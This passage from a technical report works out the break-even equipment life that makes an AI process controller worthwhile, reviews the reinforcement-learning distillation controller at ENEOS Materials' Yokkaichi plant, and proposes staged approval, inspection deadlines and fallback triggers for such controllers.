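Let C be the cost of an overhaul, L₀ the years between overhauls under the baseline controller and S the yearly saving. Overhauls cost C/L₀ a year on average under the baseline and C/L under an AI controller that shortens the interval to L. The AI controller comes out ahead if the increase is less than S, which means that L must be longer than the break-even life:

L* = C / (C/L₀ + S)

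If an overhaul costs $300,000 every 10 years and the AI controller saves $50,000 a year, L* is 300,000 / (30,000 + 50,000), or 3.75 years. The formula ignores discounting and downtime. Discounting at 5% a year only raises L* to 3.8 years, but downtime can change the result a great deal.

| Change to the example | Break-even life |
|---|---|
| None | 3.75 years |
| Saving of $25,000 a year | 5.5 years |
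| Saving of $100,000 a year | 2.3 years |
| Baseline life of 20 years | 4.6 years |
| Overhaul cost of $1,000,000 | 6.7 years |
| Every overhaul also causes $300,000 of lost production | 5.5 years |
| Only the AI-run machine breaks down without warning, adding $200,000 each time | 6.25 years |

In the last row, the outage cost O applies only to the AI controller, so L* becomes (C + O) / (C/L₀ + S). If each breakdown cost $500,000, L* would be 10 years, so the AI controller would break even only if the equipment lasted as long as it does under the baseline.

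A short trial estimates the ratio of damage rates better than it estimates years of life, so it helps to rewrite the formula as a ratio:

highest acceptable damage ratio = L₀/L* = 1 + S × L₀/C

In the main example, this ratio is 2.67. In the earlier fatigue example, where twelve shorter cycles a day replaced two full ones, the ratio for a weld was about 1.3. At 1.3, more frequent overhauls would add $9,000 a year in costs, and the owner would still be $41,000 ahead.

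But using the whole saving in this formula can justify a harmful action. In the chiller table, only $15,000 of the saving depends on the extra starts, so the break-even life for those starts alone is 6.7 years. If they cut the compressor's life to 5 years, overhauls cost an extra $30,000 a year. The full strategy still passes the 3.75-year test and leaves the owner $20,000 a year better off than the baseline, but forbidding the extra starts would increase that gain to $35,000.

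If a strategy wears out several parts, the owner has to add up their extra costs and compare the total with S. The formula doesn't apply to a part whose failure could injure people.

### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

The longest documented run of a reinforcement-learning controller in a chemical plant appears to be at the ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The controller operates a distillation column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Waste heat from other processes warms the column, and steam supplies the rest of the heat. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible.

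Yokogawa, the automation company that built the controllers at the Fadhili gas plant, trained this controller in a simulator. Engineers then checked it against past records and live data (Yokogawa, 2022). For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted.

The AI controller took over the valves on 17 January 2022 and ran them for 35 days with no manual takeover and no off-specification product. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall that operators phoned to ask whether they could stop it, because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of.

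The test then continued for about a year, through outdoor temperature changes of about 40 °C. Yokogawa (2023) reported 40% less steam use than under manual control, and ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system. Control Global reported that by 2026 the system had been in service for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, "without model-related problems".

The steam saving is plausible because the controller replaced steam with waste heat that the operators hadn't been able to use fully, but its size is less clear. A footnote in Yokogawa's 2023 announcement limits the 40% figure to steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the whole column's steam consumption. If level control accounted for a third of the column's steam, cutting that part by 40% would reduce the total by about 13%.

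Almost all of this evidence comes from the supplier or its customer. Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage, and Donepudi and colleagues work for Yokogawa or a subsidiary. In Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), a Yokogawa consultant says the customer calculated and approved the related cut of up to 40% in carbon dioxide emissions.

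The phrase "without model-related problems" describes the software and is not an inspection result. The published accounts cover quality, yield, energy and workload, but not valve travel, fouling rates or inspection findings. ENEOS Materials' *スマート保安官民協議会 高圧ガス保安部会 進捗報告* (2024), a Japanese-language update for a government safety council, lists the controller as in continuous operation and describes trials of drones that look for corrosion on high pipework, but it does not report the column's condition.

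This gap in the record isn't evidence of damage, and the plant may well have inspected the column during its shutdowns. The two valves deserve attention because the controller moves them at the same time, in patterns the operators didn't use. So do the heat exchangers, because butadiene can form solid polymer on hot surfaces. This fouling may have slowed if the waste heat is cooler than the steam it replaced.

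Any inspection records from the shutdown that ended the first run could serve as a baseline for later damage. According to Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the company required at least 30 days of AI control before a scheduled shutdown, and the run ended when that maintenance began. An inspection then would have found mostly wear from manual operation, so comparing it with later inspections could show whether the damage rate had changed.

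Such a comparison would cover more than one version of the software. Yokogawa's success story says a new version started in April 2022, after the shutdown, but the 2023 announcement says the same model stayed in use after changes to the plant. The two statements may refer to different shutdowns.

Other AI controllers have run for long periods. ENEOS (2023) reported that a system it developed with the company Preferred Networks had run a butadiene unit at its Kawasaki refinery since January 2023. Google's direct control of data-centre cooling began before the Yokkaichi test, but Gamble and Gao's performance chart covers less than a year.

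### Evidence due at each stage

The Yokkaichi project gave the AI controller more authority in steps. An owner can do the same and require evidence about the equipment at each step.

| Stage | What the AI controller may do | Evidence due before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommend settings for operators to accept or reject | Stress logs, damage estimates and the operators' reasons for rejecting advice |
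| Narrow live control, for weeks | Choose settings within the range the baseline has used safely | Measured saving and its sources; starts, valve reversals and temperature swings |
| Live control for a year | Use a wider range, extended in small steps | Fouling rates, corrosion-probe readings and catalyst activity in each season |
| Operation until the first shutdown inspection | Continue with the same software and limits | Wall thickness, cracks, deposits and valve wear, compared with the last inspection under the baseline |
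| Routine operation | Run without a fixed end date | Yearly damage estimates, later inspections and a new review after any major change |

In the advice stage, unlike in shadow mode, accepted recommendations reach the equipment, so the log records real stress. But operators may reject the harshest recommendations, in which case the logged stress will be lower than it would be under full AI control.

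A formal risk review also belongs in the advice stage. *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*, from Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency (FDMA), explains how to connect the assessment of an AI system with two standard methods of plant risk analysis. In one, a hazard and operability study, a team asks what would happen if each flow, temperature or pressure were higher or lower than intended. The team could also ask about more frequent starts and faster temperature changes. In the other, the team lists the ways each component can fail.

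Gamble and Gao restricted the Google controller at first and planned to expand its limits later for larger savings. Each expansion may let equipment run hotter, run slower or switch more often than the earlier damage evidence covered, so the engineers should check the stress logs again before the next one.

A sensible deadline for the first inspection is half the break-even life, or just under two years in the main example, even if the next routine shutdown is later. If the part started new and its life under the AI controller equals the break-even life, it will be about half worn by then. Fatigue cracks may still be too small to find, so a clean inspection is weaker evidence than a bad one. If the part can't be inspected before the shutdown, the owner can keep the controller within the narrow range until then.

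### When the baseline should take over again

In the chiller trials, control returned to the baseline automatically if the AI controller exceeded a limit by more than a tolerable amount or failed to produce any valid settings. Luo and colleagues and the building-system provider could also switch it off by hand. Afterwards, someone had to flip a switch to restart it.

These triggers respond to sudden problems, but slow damage needs its own triggers. The acceptable damage ratio in the main example is 2.67. If the engineers think their estimate of the ratio could be too low by a factor of two, they should return control to the baseline when the estimate stays above about 1.3 for a month. They should also do so if a sensor used for the estimate fails or if an inspection finds much more damage than the model predicted. If the damage is reversible, cleaning the equipment and tightening the limits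 may be enough.

Switching back can stress the equipment if the setpoints change suddenly, so Gamble and Gao's safety measures include a smooth transfer. Engineers should count these handovers in the stress log, since a controller that trips out every day adds stress cycles.

The baseline also has to remain usable. At Yokkaichi it was operators moving valves by hand, and after four years some may have had little practice. Running the baseline for a few days each quarter would keep their skills current and update the energy comparison. Otherwise the plant would be measuring the saving against an old record, from before the equipment aged and went through several cleanings.

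The Yokkaichi staff said they wanted to keep the column's liquid level within about 2% of its target instead of 5%. Tighter control often requires more valve movement, so an owner making a similar change should go back to the narrow live stage and count valve reversals again.

### What waiting costs

One objection to staged approval is that each month of delay loses savings, about $4,200 in the main example. If the AI controller wears the equipment less than the baseline does, the delay also adds wear that the controller would have avoided.

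This objection is strong when the damage is reversible. In the earlier fouling example, cleaning the exchanger cost $18,000, less than five months of savings. An owner in that position can usually let the controller run, measure the fouling and clean the exchanger early if necessary.

Deciding whether to risk permanent damage requires estimating its probability. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the AI controller cuts a compressor's life from 10 years to 2, and a 70% chance that it has no effect. In the bad case, a year of operation uses an extra 40% of the compressor's life, worth $120,000 if an overhaul costs $300,000. The average extra damage is therefore $36,000, which is less than the $50,000 saving, so running the controller for the year gains $14,000 on average. If a failure would cost $1,000,000 including lost production, the average extra damage rises to $120,000, and running the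 controller loses $70,000 on average.

Waiting is useful only if it produces evidence, so the owner needs to run the controller in some limited way during the delay. Faster instruments can shorten the delay. In the earlier corrosion example, telling the controllers apart took two years with a hand-held gauge and 73 days with fixed sensors. If the owner forgoes the full saving of $50,000 a year until the result is clear, the delay costs $100,000 with the gauge and $10,000 with the sensors. The owner could spend up to $90,000 more on the sensors than on the gauge without losing money overall.

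A few months of extra measurement is also short compared with a typical project. The Yokogawa consultant estimates that a deployment takes one to two years. The Yokkaichi project took 18 months up to the end of the 35-day run, including six months in which operators reviewed recommendations and applied the ones they accepted. The plant may therefore have gained part of the saving during those six months.

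Owners with several similar machines can put some of them under the AI controller first, rather than all or none. An owner of ten compressors, for example, could run two under it until their first inspection. That would earn roughly a fifth of the saving and expose only a fifth of the equipment to any extra wear.
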